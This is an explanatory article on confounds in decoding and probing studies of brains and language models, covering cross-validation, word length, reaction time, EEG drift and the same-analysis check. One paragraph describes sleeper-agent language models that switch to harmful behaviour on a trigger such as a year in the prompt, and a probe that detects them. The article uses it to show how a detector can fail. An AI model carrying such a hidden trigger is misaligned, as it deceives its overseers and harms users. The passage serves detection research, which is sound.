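# Controlling for confounds when decoding information from brains and neural networks

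## What a decoding result shows

Decoding means predicting a property of a stimulus or task from the activity of the system that processes it. The system can be a brain, which researchers observe with a scanner or sensors on the head, or an artificial neural network, whose internal numbers (its activations) they can save directly. Researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts activity patterns into labelled classes, and then test whether it labels new patterns correctly. If it can tell the patterns that "owl" and "crocodile" evoke from those that "cup" and "screwdriver" evoke, the activity carries some information that separates these words, but that information may not be about whether they name living things.

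Neuroscientists call the method multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) when the classifier uses the joint pattern of many measurements. These may be the voxels of a functional MRI scan (the small cubes into which the scan divides the brain), the sensors of an electrical or magnetic recording, or single neurons. The joint pattern can carry information that no single measurement shows. *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* describes an experiment on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception alternates between the two. Used alone, each of ten sensors at the back of the head predicted what the person was seeing with less than 51.5% accuracy, which is chance level. Together, the ten sensors were only a few percentage points less accurate than the best result, about 75%. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting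 encoding and decoding models*, explain one way this can happen. Suppose one voxel contains signal plus noise and its neighbour contains only the same noise. The neighbour is useless alone, but subtracting it from the first voxel removes the noise.

In machine learning, the classifier is usually called a probe, and researchers train it on the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to 2015 for language processing and 2016 for vision networks. Neuroscientists had already been training classifiers on brain activity for over a decade. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, give one definition for both fields. A set of stimuli evokes activations $X$, and the researcher has a set of features $Y$, defined independently of the system. A probe is a model trained on labelled examples to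 find the best mapping between $X$ and $Y$ within a family of functions the researcher chooses.

### One analysis from start to finish

*Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016) works through a complete example. Twenty volunteers viewed 48 pictures, 24 of animate things such as a parrot and 24 of inanimate things such as a chair, while a magnetoencephalography (MEG) machine measured the magnetic field around their heads with 160 sensors. Each picture was shown 32 times, for 66 milliseconds each time, giving 1,536 trials per person. Each trial has an activity pattern, which consists of 160 numbers at each moment, and a label of "animate" or "inanimate", which is determined only by the picture. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged trials of the same picture in groups of four and compressed the 160 channels into about 48 components.

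Then comes the classifier. They compared several kinds, but most brain studies use a linear one, which computes a weighted sum of the measurements,

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b,$$

and answers "animate" when $s$ is above zero. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the answers fit the training labels as well as possible.

A classifier with many weights can fit its training trials even if the patterns contain no information about the label, so it has to be tested on other trials. The standard procedure is k-fold cross-validation. The researcher splits the data into $k$ parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been the test set once. Grootswagers and colleagues also ran their analysis without cross-validation, and accuracy rose above chance before the picture had appeared.

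The meaning of a decoding result depends on which data the researcher holds out for testing. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a classifier trained to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It will succeed on new recordings of the same two photographs almost anywhere in the visual system, including the retina, because the images differ in many ways. Adding more photographs does not help if the same ones appear in training and test. To show that the recordings carry information about the categories, the researcher has to test the classifier on new cats and dogs. Grootswagers and colleagues therefore held out all trials of a given picture together.

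*The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examined 19 papers that used one public dataset of electrical brain recordings (EEG), in which ten people each saw 72 images 72 times. At least 18 of the papers tested their classifiers on new recordings of images already used in training. Kilgallen and colleagues reran models from those papers and estimated that this had inflated accuracy by 4.46 to 7.42%. When they sorted the images into made-up categories with nothing in common, the flawed procedure appeared to decode those too.

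The last step compares the score with chance, which is 50% for two equally common classes. In the MEG example, accuracy stayed at 50% until the picture appeared and rose above it about 80 milliseconds later. Scores in this field tend to be modest, and Robinson, Quek and Carlson (2023), in *Visual Representations*, give 60% as common for decoding over time. They look for a reliable difference from chance and warn against treating accuracy as the size of an effect, because it depends on the number of trials, the filtering and the averaging.

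Accuracy is also misleading when one class is more common. If 90% of the pictures are animate, a classifier that always outputs "animate" scores 90%. One remedy is to average the accuracies of the two classes. Another, common in work on language models, is to use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the target class gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen member of the other class, with ties counting half. The expected AUROC is 0.5 for chance performance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

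### The same steps in an artificial network

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) applies the same procedure to two language models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The stimuli are short texts such as product reviews, and the labels are properties such as negative sentiment. Klein runs each text through the frozen model, averages the activations over the words at one of seven depths, fits a linear readout to 2,000 labelled texts, and reports AUROC on held-out texts. Layers take the place of brain regions or moments in time. For vision networks, the stimuli are images and the procedure is otherwise the same. Ivanova and colleagues recount that one of the earliest probing studies found that object categories become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

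Artificial networks are much easier to record from than brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that researchers can record every neuron of a network for as many stimuli as they like, often millions, while neuroscientists have a limited choice of neurons and stimuli. A network also normally returns the same activations each time it receives the same input. If a decoder reaches only 70% accuracy on a brain, the code may mix the categories or the instrument may be noisy, but instrument noise can't explain a probe's errors on a network.

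Conclusions from decoding are no safer for neural networks than for brains. Without measurement noise, confounds are easier to decode along with the information of interest, so a probe can pick up a faint trace of prompt format that would be lost in scanner noise. Activations also often have thousands of dimensions per word. When there are more dimensions than training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the training set, including a random one, so testing on new stimuli is as necessary as it is with brain data.

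### Why a confound can produce the score

The target property is the one the researcher wants to show is represented. A confound is another variable, associated with the target property, that could produce the decoding score. Many recent papers call it a nuisance. In the MEG experiment, hand movement could have been a confound, because volunteers pressed one button for animate pictures and another for inanimate ones. If this assignment had stayed fixed, the classifier could have scored well by decoding the movement, so the researchers swapped the buttons between blocks.

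In a hypothetical study, a researcher presents 400 nouns to a person in a scanner or to a language model to find out whether the activity represents the difference between living and nonliving things. Half the nouns name living things, and these happen to be mostly short words, while the rest are mostly long.

| | Short words | Long words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living | 160 ("owl") | 40 ("crocodile") | 200 |
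| Nonliving | 40 ("cup") | 160 ("screwdriver") | 200 |

In this set, 80% of the living nouns are short and 80% of the nonliving nouns are long. A classifier that uses only length, and answers "living" for every short word, gets 320 of the 400 nouns right, for an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.80. Cross-validation doesn't prevent this, even when every test noun is new to the classifier, because length is associated with the target property in the new nouns too. The researcher could therefore truthfully report 80% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%, when decoding from a system that registers only the length of the words.

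Agreement this strong is common. In a collection of biographies that Klein used, 85% of the surgeons were men and 91% of the nurses were women. Length also causes problems in practice. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar people and places, matched name lengths when selecting famous names, but could not do so for the names of people and places each participant knew personally, and had to correct for length afterwards.

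Nothing in the training procedure favours the target property over the confound. The procedure receives patterns and labels, and the labels might as well be 0 and 1. Any direction in the activity that lowers the error gets weight, and if length leaves a stronger and cleaner trace than livingness, length gets most of it. A mixture of the two is also possible, and Klein gives a short argument that even a perfect score cannot rule one out. Let $T$ be the target property and $N$ the confound, each 0 or 1, and compare two readouts:

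$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N \quad (0 < \alpha < 1).$$

Under $s_2$, every stimulus with $T = 1$ scores at least 1, and every stimulus with $T = 0$ scores at most $\alpha < 1$. Both readouts therefore rank all positives above all negatives and have an AUROC of 1. But $s_2$, unlike $s_1$, changes whenever the confound changes.

Klein's experiments show that a probe can rely on a confound that the researcher's sample introduced. In natural product reviews, whether the reviewer writes in the first person is almost unrelated to sentiment. Klein resampled the training reviews so that the two agreed 90% of the time. In one model, adding or removing a first-person reference then shifted the sentiment score by 11 to 22% of the gap between negative and positive reviews. This range covers the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best. When the training data had no such agreement,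 the systematic shift mostly disappeared.

For many semantic properties, no sample is entirely free of confounds. Robinson and colleagues observe that bananas tend to be curved and leaves green, so object categories always differ in visual features as well as in meaning. They consider this a persistent problem for object decoding.

Using an encoder instead of a decoder can reduce the problem but does not remove it. Decoders predict features from activity, $X \to Y$. Encoders predict activity from features, $Y \to X$, and measure how much of the variation in the activity a set of features explains. Ivanova and colleagues recommend encoders for comparing rival descriptions of a system, because two feature sets may be equally decodable while one explains far more of the activity. For the nouns, an encoder could include both length and livingness as predictors, which a decoder for "living" does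 not do, but the researcher has to think of length first. Where the two features overlap, an encoder's results do not show which of them accounts for the shared part. Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution that the weight of each predictor depends on which others are in the model.

### Decoding from the retina

How much a score means also depends on how powerful the classifier is. Everything the brain learns about a picture by looking at it passes through the retina. If activity deep in visual cortex distinguishes cats from dogs, activity in the retina must have contained the means to do so. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality: when a property $Y$ affects a later stage $X_2$ only through an earlier stage $X_1$,

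$$I(Y; X_2) \le I(Y; X_1),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable tells about another. Processing can discard information about the stimulus or rearrange it, but cannot add any. A classifier of unlimited power, with unlimited data, could therefore label cats and dogs from the retina, and nobody would conclude that the retina recognises dogs. Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina".

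The same problem arises with language models. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input, so accuracy shows little without a baseline. The probe may be computing the property itself, while the network merely passes the text along.

Researchers usually restrict the classifier, most often to a linear one. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the retina's patterns for cats and dogs as "hopelessly entangled", meaning that no weighted sum of the retinal responses can separate new cats from new dogs. If a weighted sum succeeds at a later stage of processing, the system has rearranged the information into a form that a single downstream neuron could read. They call such information "explicit".

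Not everyone accepts the restriction. Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. That seems right as a claim about information, but the retina example shows how little we learn from such an estimate. Ivanova and colleagues accept either simple or complex probes, provided the choice fits the research question. They doubt that a linear probe accurately reflects what the rest of the system can read, since real neurons and most transitions between network layers are nonlinear. However, powerful probes can memorise arbitrary labels, so researchers compare a probe's performance on the real task with its performance on a control task, where the labels are assigned arbitrarily.

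Using a linear classifier does not control for confounds. A confound such as word length may well be linearly readable, in which case a linear probe will detect it as readily as a complex one. Restricting the probe limits what it can compute but does not affect which of the readable properties it uses.

### Present, easy to read out, in use

Reports of successful decoding tend to slide between three claims, and they need different evidence.

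The weakest claim is that the information is *present*. Strictly, this means only that the activity and the property share some mutual information, which can be true for uninteresting reasons. In the noun example, word length alone supplies about 0.28 bits of information about "living", out of a possible 1 bit. A system that registered only length would therefore contain information about living things, and "living is decodable" would be literally correct. The researcher wants to establish that the activity distinguishes living from nonliving beyond what length and other confounds provide, and the decoding score alone does not show this.

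Showing that information is *easy to read out* requires a simple classifier and new stimuli, as the retina example illustrates. This is a claim about the information's format, so comparing layers or brain regions is often more informative than any single score. A failure to decode is harder to interpret than a success. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advise against concluding from a low score that a property is absent, since the probe may have been too weak to find it.

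Decoding information from a system's activity does not show that the system *uses* that information. Robinson and colleagues describe an EEG study in which brain responses distinguished real faces from realistic computer-generated ones about 170 milliseconds after they appeared, although the participants could not tell them apart. Ivanova and colleagues cite a similar result for language networks, where probes recovered a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs. Barez and colleagues add that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Showing that a system uses the information requires other evidence, chiefly from altering the activity and observing what the system then does.

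Some purposes need only the weaker claims. Barez and colleagues discuss a probe for "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, switches on harmful behaviour. A linear probe identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. For an alarm of this kind, it hardly matters whether the model uses the direction the probe found, as long as that direction tracks the harmful behaviour. If it instead tracks a confound that accompanied the behaviour in the test, the alarm will fail when the two no longer occur together.

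## Listing the confounds that could explain the result

Other confounds are harder to notice than word length was in the noun example, and some can't be removed after the data are collected, so researchers need to list them before recording anything. They can check the stimuli, the task, the subject's behaviour and the recording for anything besides the target property that differs between the classes.

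For the MEG experiment with animate and inanimate pictures, the list might start with the stimuli, since animals tend to have rounder outlines than furniture and tools, and many have fur. The task adds another confound because each answer has its own button. Behaviour may also differ, if people recognise animals faster or look longer at their faces. If most of the animals came early in the session, the recordings of the two classes would also differ in how tired the volunteer was and how far the head had moved. Training slides from NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, divide confounds into those in the experimental design and those in the results. Researchers can find design confounds by going through the stimuli and the trial schedule. Confounds in the results, such as slower answers for one class, appear only when people do the task, so researchers have to plan to measure response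 times, errors and movements.

A decoding study has to list more confounds than a conventional one. A conventional analysis tests whether average activity is higher in one condition than in another, but a classifier can use any difference between the two distributions, including a difference in spread (Hebart and Baker, 2017). Suppose a voxel's responses average zero in both conditions, but stay very close to zero in condition A and have a standard deviation of 2 in condition B. A classifier that labels every value above 1 as B gets nearly all of A right and 31% of B, for an accuracy of about 65%. The experimental design alone can create such a difference. fMRI researchers often decode from estimates of the response to each condition, which are noisier when a condition has fewer trials or when a button press follows it more often.

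### Difficulty and reaction time

By 2013, several fMRI studies had reported using activity in prefrontal cortex to decode which rule a person was following, such as "press left for red, right for green". Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, reproduced this in a new experiment. Decoding succeeded in prefrontal regions where a conventional analysis found no difference between the rules. However, reaction time differed between the rules within individual participants, though not across the group, and the decoding result disappeared when Todd and colleagues controlled for it. Successful decoding therefore does not by itself show that these regions represent the rules in fine-grained patterns that averaging misses.

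Discover Magazine gives the example of two very similar tasks, imagining apples and imagining bananas. Some people find apples harder to imagine, perhaps because they had a banana for breakfast, and others find bananas harder. Many brain areas become more active when a person concentrates, so activity in such an area distinguishes the two tasks in each individual, although the area may have nothing to do with fruit.

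Let $d_i$ be the difference in activity between tasks A and B in person $i$, and suppose that it comes entirely from difficulty. Ten of 20 people find A harder, with $d_i = +1$, and ten find B harder, with $d_i = -1$. A conventional group analysis averages the $d_i$ and gets zero. A decoding study usually trains a separate classifier for each person, and each classifier learns whichever direction holds for that person. If the trial-to-trial noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best achievable accuracy is

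$$a_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|d_i|}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the size of $d_i$ matters, not its sign. With $\sigma = 1$, the accuracy is 69% for all 20 people. The group test then compares an average of 69% with a chance level of 50%, and the effect of difficulty looks like a representation of the task.

This undermines a standard safeguard, balancing a confound across people. If half the volunteers press left for "animate" and the other half press right, the effect of the button cancels in the group average, but each person's classifier can still decode which hand they used. Swapping the buttons within each person, as in the MEG experiment, avoids this.

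Some direct evidence suggests that difficulty changes multi-voxel patterns. In *Effect of task difficulty on blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal*, volunteers judged directions of motion, and the researchers varied the difficulty by changing the angle between the directions. Average activity in seven visual regions showed no effect of difficulty, but in all seven, patterns from blocks of the same difficulty resembled each other more than patterns from blocks of different difficulty. Since the angle changed along with the difficulty, some of this pattern difference may reflect the stimuli.

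It is less clear how often reaction time explains rule decoding. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) replied to Todd and colleagues in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*. They tried two ways of removing the effect of reaction time from their own data and found that it had contributed almost nothing. They agree that decoding gains sensitivity and loses specificity, but don't think this is a reason to go back to a less sensitive method. *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* reports a similar result for multistep tasks, where adding differences in reaction time to the model did not change the main findings. Some researchers now account for reaction time from the start. In *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, each trial is modelled as lasting until the participant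 answers, so slow trials get a longer predicted brain response.

These results are compatible with Todd's because the size of the confound depends on the tasks and the people. Researchers therefore have to check reaction times person by person in each new dataset, since the confound can be present even when group averages are equal. Whether the confound is a problem also depends on the claim. According to Discover Magazine, Todd and colleagues object to concluding that a region represents a piece of information, but not to concluding that its activity can predict behaviour.

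### Visual features of the stimuli

To find out how much visual features contribute to decoding object categories, researchers can scramble the pictures so that nobody recognises the objects, while preserving as many features as possible. Phase scrambling, for example, preserves how much contrast an image has at each scale and orientation but randomises where that contrast falls in the image.

Pictures of faces, bottles and houses scrambled this way in small patches still evoke EEG patterns that differ by category. The differences appear about 80 milliseconds after the picture, as early as they do for intact pictures. Until about 120 milliseconds, responses to the scrambled pictures account for responses to the intact ones as well as the noise in the data allows. Differences between the scrambled categories fade after 400 to 500 milliseconds, while those between the intact ones last at least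 800. Decoding the category at 100 milliseconds is therefore poor evidence that the brain has registered what the object is.

*Untangling featural and conceptual object representations* (Grootswagers, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) ran a related test on two properties at once. It used 120 pictures of large and small animals and large and small objects, together with "texforms", scrambled versions that preserve texture and some form. Twenty people saw all the texforms before any intact picture, so they could not know what the texforms came from. The pictures appeared in streams at 5, 20, 30 or 60 per second, because faster streams limit how far the brain processes each one. The researchers tested the classifiers on pictures they had not used in training.

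| | Intact pictures | Texforms |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | Decodable at 5, 20 and 30 per second | Decodable only at 5 per second, between 300 and 400 milliseconds |
| Large or small in real life | Decodable at 5 and 20 per second | Not decodable at any speed |

Classifiers trained on the animacy of intact pictures also worked to some extent on texforms, and vice versa. This cross-decoding (training a classifier under one condition and testing it under another) shows that part of the animacy pattern comes from features that both versions share. There was no sign of a shared pattern for size.

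The decoding of size may not reflect meaning, because scrambling also destroys visual features, such as clear outlines, that a classifier for intact pictures could be using. Successful decoding from scrambled pictures shows that the surviving features are enough for decoding, but a failure to decode rules out only those features. The intact pictures also always came second, which Grootswagers and colleagues acknowledge may have improved decoding of their animacy. They cite conflicting evidence on outlines. In one study, decoding could not distinguish animate from inanimate objects when their shapes matched closely, while in others it generalised to new objects with different shapes.

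Differences between people can help rule out visual confounds. In *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition*, participants saw the same cues but valued them differently. If the brain patterns reflected only how the cues looked, each person's patterns would match other people's values as well as their own. Instead, they matched the person's own values better between 600 and 760 milliseconds and between 840 and 920 milliseconds. This comparison cannot rule out confounds that also differ between people, such as responding faster to cues they like, so the researchers also removed the effect of reaction time. The representations of reward and difficulty remained significant.

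### Time of recording

EEG signals drift slowly over a session for reasons unrelated to the stimuli, such as changes in the electrical potential of the skin. Two recordings made within the same half minute therefore resemble each other more than recordings made ten minutes apart. This drift becomes a confound if the classes are recorded in different parts of the session.

A widely used dataset from a team including Concetto Spampinato has this problem. Six people saw 50 images from each of 40 classes, such as pandas, pizzas and grand pianos, for half a second per image. All 50 images of a class appeared in one 25-second block, followed by 10 seconds of blank screen. The team split the images at random into training and test sets, so every test trial came from the same block as many training trials. They reported 82.9% accuracy, where chance was 2.5%.

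Li, Johansen and colleagues argued in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* that the classifier was identifying the block rather than the picture, and they reported several results that supported this.

- On the original data, accuracy stayed high even when the classifier saw a single one-millisecond sample from a random moment in each trial. A brain response to a picture unfolds over time, so this should have done serious damage.
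- When they recorded new data with the classes in random order, accuracy fell to chance.
- When they gave those randomised trials arbitrary labels, according to the block each trial came from, accuracy rose to the level of the original study, although the blocks now contained a mixture of classes.
- Filtering the slowest fluctuations out of the original data reduced accuracy from about 93% to 32%.

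They also retested the original data with whole blocks held out, and accuracy fell to chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person saw each class in only one block, so the training examples for a held-out class had to come from other people, whose brain signals differ. The researchers' own recordings allow a cleaner comparison, because the same person went through all the classes several times. When they trained on one run and tested on another with a different class order, accuracy was also at chance.

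The dataset's creators, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They conceded that slow drift had inflated the original score, but maintained that accuracy was still about 50% after proper filtering. They also tested the classifier on the blank screens between blocks. A classifier that relied on drift should have assigned these blanks to the class just before or just after, but theirs did so only slightly more often than chance. When they repeated the test with random order and arbitrary block labels, accuracy was again only slightly above chance. They attributed the much larger effect in the data of Li and colleagues to analysing each person separately and to sessions of over 23 minutes without reported breaks, compared with about 4 minutes in the original. They argued that tired, inattentive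 volunteers produce little signal besides drift.

The blank-screen result suggests that simple electrical drift was weaker in the original recordings. But it cannot exclude a state that lasts only as long as the block, such as a change in alertness once the viewer realises that 50 pictures of pandas are coming. The remaining 50% still comes from test trials that share their blocks with training trials, so nobody can say how much of it reflects the pictures.

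A larger experiment makes it doubtful that much of it does. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues recorded 40,000 trials from one man, with 1,000 images of each of 40 classes shown in random order. Each of the 100 runs showed a clear average response when images appeared, so he was evidently looking at them. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0% accuracy, reliably above chance (2.5%) but far below 50%. They write that "the EEG signal encodes a clock". They add that recording training and test data in separate sessions does not help if the classes come in the same order both times, because similar slow changes can recur in each session.

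### Eye and body movements

Movements change brain activity and also add signals to the recording that do not come from the brain. A rotating eyeball produces voltages that EEG electrodes pick up, and a small nod shifts brain tissue from one fMRI voxel into the next. If people look at the eyes of an animal and the handle of a cup, a classifier could separate animals from cups by gaze.

Researchers often leave out the most affected sensors as a precaution. In *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Generated Action Sequences*, researchers used EEG from the second before a movement to try to decode whether a person had chosen the action or was responding to a stimulus. They excluded the channels that record eye movements and three electrodes over visual cortex. This reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it, because voltages from the eyes and visual cortex spread across the scalp to the remaining electrodes.

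A movement confound can emerge during an experiment. *Role of the left intraparietal sulcus in the comprehension of action intensity* compared fMRI patterns from gripping at different strengths with patterns from sentences about actions of different intensity. Its main finding was cross-decoding between the two in a region of the left parietal lobe. But measurements before and after the experiment showed that some participants' force in the weak-grip condition had changed. If their force drifted gradually during scanning, it could have influenced the patterns.

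The researchers excluded the five participants with the largest changes, repeated the analysis on the other 19, and got largely the same result. They also found no significant correlation between a participant's change in force and decoding accuracy. These checks are only slightly reassuring, because the remaining 19 still tended to grip harder afterwards in the weak condition, and a moderate correlation can easily go undetected in a sample of 24. Recording force throughout the scan would have been more informative.

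### Confounds in network studies

An artificial network whose weights stay fixed doesn't get tired or move its eyes, and if each input goes through it separately, the order of the inputs makes no difference. The list for a network study is therefore mostly about the stimuli. It is still long, because researchers often take thousands of examples from existing collections or generate them automatically, and nobody reads them all. Besides prompt format, the usual suspects are these:

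| Confound | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Word identity | Some words occur mostly in one class, such as "refund" in negative reviews. |
| Length | One class needs more words, for instance when the researcher makes false statements by adding "not". |
| Position | The word under study comes later in the sentence in one class, and its activations carry a trace of its position. |
| Template | The researcher generates each class from its own sentence pattern. |
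| Source dataset | Each class comes from a different collection, with its own topics, punctuation and style. |
| Background (images) | Photographers find cows on grass and boats on water. |
| Texture (images) | Animals have fur or feathers, while most tools have smooth surfaces. |

The source dataset is especially important to check because it usually introduces several of the other confounds. If a researcher takes harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, the two classes may differ in length, vocabulary and spelling, and removing only one of these differences leaves the others in place.

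### Running the same analysis on the confound

*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) proposes a check for whether a suspected confound could produce the score. The researcher replaces the brain data with the values of the confound and runs the same analysis, with the same classifier, cross-validation and statistical test. The paper's main example shows why the analysis has to be the same.

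An experiment has four runs, with one trial of condition A and one of condition B in each. To keep trial order from becoming a confound, A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the conditions have no effect at all, and the activity depends only on whether a trial is first or second:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A, B | A, B | B, A | B, A |
| Activity | 10, 20 | 10, 20 | 10, 20 | 10, 20 |

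Both conditions average 15, so a t-test, the standard comparison of two averages, correctly finds no difference. Suppose a researcher then trains a classifier to decode the condition, holding out one run at a time. With run 1 held out, the training values are 10, 20 and 20 for A, and 20, 10 and 10 for B, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. But in run 1, A has the low value and B the high one, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens with every other run, so the accuracy is 0% instead of the expected 50%. This happens because holding out a run unbalances the training set, even though the order was balanced across the whole experiment.

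A researcher puzzled by this result might check reaction times. If people respond more slowly on second trials, the reaction times follow the same pattern as the activity, but the usual t-test finds no difference between conditions. Running the decoding analysis on the reaction times gives 0% accuracy, which reveals the problem.

Görgen and colleagues recommend running the analysis on three kinds of substitute data:

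- **Variables of the design**, such as the trial number. Decoding should succeed from the condition itself and stay at chance for everything else.
- **Control measurements**, such as reaction times, eye position or head movement.
- **Simulated data with no effect**, repeated many times, to find out how often the whole procedure produces a false positive.

Only the control measurements require an experiment. Researchers can do the other two before recruiting anyone, while they can still change the schedule. They can also test a proposed remedy the same way. In the four-run example, choosing the order at random in each run gives 50% accuracy on average, but any single experiment scores 0%, 75% or 100%. Holding out two runs at a time, one with each order, always gives 50%.

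The same check would expose several of the confounds above. For the 400 nouns, a classifier given only word length scores about 80%. In the EEG block design, a classifier given only the trial number is almost always right if it labels each trial like its nearest neighbours in time. It would be close to chance if the trials were in random order. For the rule experiments, the researcher would decode the rule from each person's reaction times and average the accuracies across people. If each person is 50 milliseconds slower under one rule, whichever rule that is, and reaction times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the average accuracy is about 60%, even when the group's average reaction time is the same for both rules.

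A high score on a confound shows only that the confound could produce the decoding result, if the activity contains information about it. A score at chance doesn't rule the confound out, because the score depends on how the researcher codes the variable. Suppose 20 photographers took the pictures, and each photographed only animals or only objects. If the researcher numbers the photographers from 1 to 20 in no particular order, a linear classifier learns little from the number. If the researcher instead uses a separate yes-or-no variable for each photographer, the classifier labels every picture correctly. Görgen and colleagues therefore suggest trying several codings of the same variable.

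If the list is long, some of these checks will come out positive by chance. Görgen and colleagues advise correcting for the number of tests only among the less likely confounds. They leave the threshold uncorrected for the few that the researcher seriously suspects, which makes those checks more likely to detect a real problem.

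## Why test several related properties instead of one

Researchers can run the analysis only on confounds they have thought of and measured. Testing more properties gives some protection against the rest. If a brain or a language model represents what nouns mean, a classifier should be able to decode "living", "edible" and "larger than a shoebox" from its activity. Word length could explain a good score for "living", but it could explain good scores for all three only if it correlated with each property. The semantically related properties that one study tests together form a property set.

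### The scores that a confound predicts

Each confound predicts a particular score for each property. Take a property whose two classes are equally common and a confound with two values, such as short and long. Suppose the confound agrees with the property at the same rate $a$ in both classes, so that a share $a$ of the living nouns are short and the same share of the nonliving nouns are long. A classifier that reads only the confound can answer "living" for short words, which is right with frequency $a$, or "living" for long words, which is right with frequency $1-a$. Training selects whichever works better, so

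$$\text{accuracy} = \max(a,\; 1-a).$$

An agreement of 0.2 is therefore as much of a problem as one of 0.8, and the confound is useless to the classifier only at 0.5. If a share $p$ of the living nouns and a share $q$ of the nonliving nouns are short, a classifier that uses only length has an accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p-q|$.

In the hypothetical study of 400 nouns, $a$ was 0.80 for "living". Suppose the researcher labels the same nouns for three more properties: whether the thing is edible, whether it is larger than a shoebox, and whether people usually find it indoors. Each property is true of 200 nouns, which have the same mix of short and long words as the other 200, so $a$ is 0.50 for all three. The top row of the table gives the profile that length alone predicts. The other rows are invented results.

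| Living ($a = 0.80$) | Edible ($a = 0.50$) | Larger than a shoebox ($a = 0.50$) | Found indoors ($a = 0.50$) | What could produce this profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | A system that registers only length |
| 71% | 51% | 49% | 50% | The same system, with some noise |
| 82% | 68% | 71% | 66% | Not length alone, which predicts chance for the last three |
| 58% | 66% | 70% | 64% | Not length alone, which must also leave little trace here, or "living" would score higher |
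| 79% | 50% | 69% | 51% | Length plus something to do with size, either a representation of size or another confound |

A score for "living" below 80% doesn't clear length of suspicion, because the activity may carry length imperfectly. If a classifier can recover length for a share $r$ of the nouns, with errors unrelated to the property, the prediction shrinks to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

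which gives 71% for "living" when $r$ is 0.85. For a property with $a = 0.5$, the prediction stays at 50% however well or badly the system registers length. Properties that are balanced against a confound are the most useful for this reason. The researcher knows what the confound predicts for them without having to estimate the noise.

Length has more than two values, so edible nouns might cluster around five and nine letters while half of them still count as short. For such confounds, the researcher can use the check that Görgen and colleagues proposed, running the whole analysis on the confound once for each property and taking the resulting scores as the predicted profile.

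### How much four successes are worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose each property is decodable with probability 0.8 if the system represents what the nouns mean, since noisy data will sometimes hide a property. Suppose also that if the system registers only length, "living" is decodable with probability 0.9 and each of the other properties with probability 0.1. The 0.1 is higher than the usual false-alarm rate of 5% to allow for slight imbalances in the stimuli.

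A success on "living" alone has a ratio of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and so slightly favours length. Each success on another property multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.1, or 8. If the four results are independent, four successes give

$$\frac{0.8^4}{0.9 \times 0.1^3} = \frac{0.4096}{0.0009} \approx 455.$$

Other outcomes give very different answers:

| Decodable properties | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
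| "Living" and all three others | 455 to 1 for representation |
| "Living" and two others | 13 to 1 for representation |
| "Living" and one other | 3 to 1 for length |
| "Living" only | 103 to 1 for length |

The probabilities are illustrative, and the ratio is sensitive to them. With 0.6 in place of 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 0.1, four successes give a ratio of only 18 to 1. The ratio also has to be combined with the researcher's prior beliefs. A ratio of 455 should move someone who thought length was ten times as likely an explanation as representation to odds of roughly 45 to 1 for representation.

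All of this depends on the confound being unrelated to most of the set. Suppose a single confound touches all four properties, and makes each decodable with probability 0.9. The ratio is then

$$\frac{0.8^4}{0.9^4} \approx 0.62,$$

and the three extra properties have added nothing. A block design can do this to every label at once, and so can a mistake in the analysis, such as testing the classifier on nouns that it saw in training.

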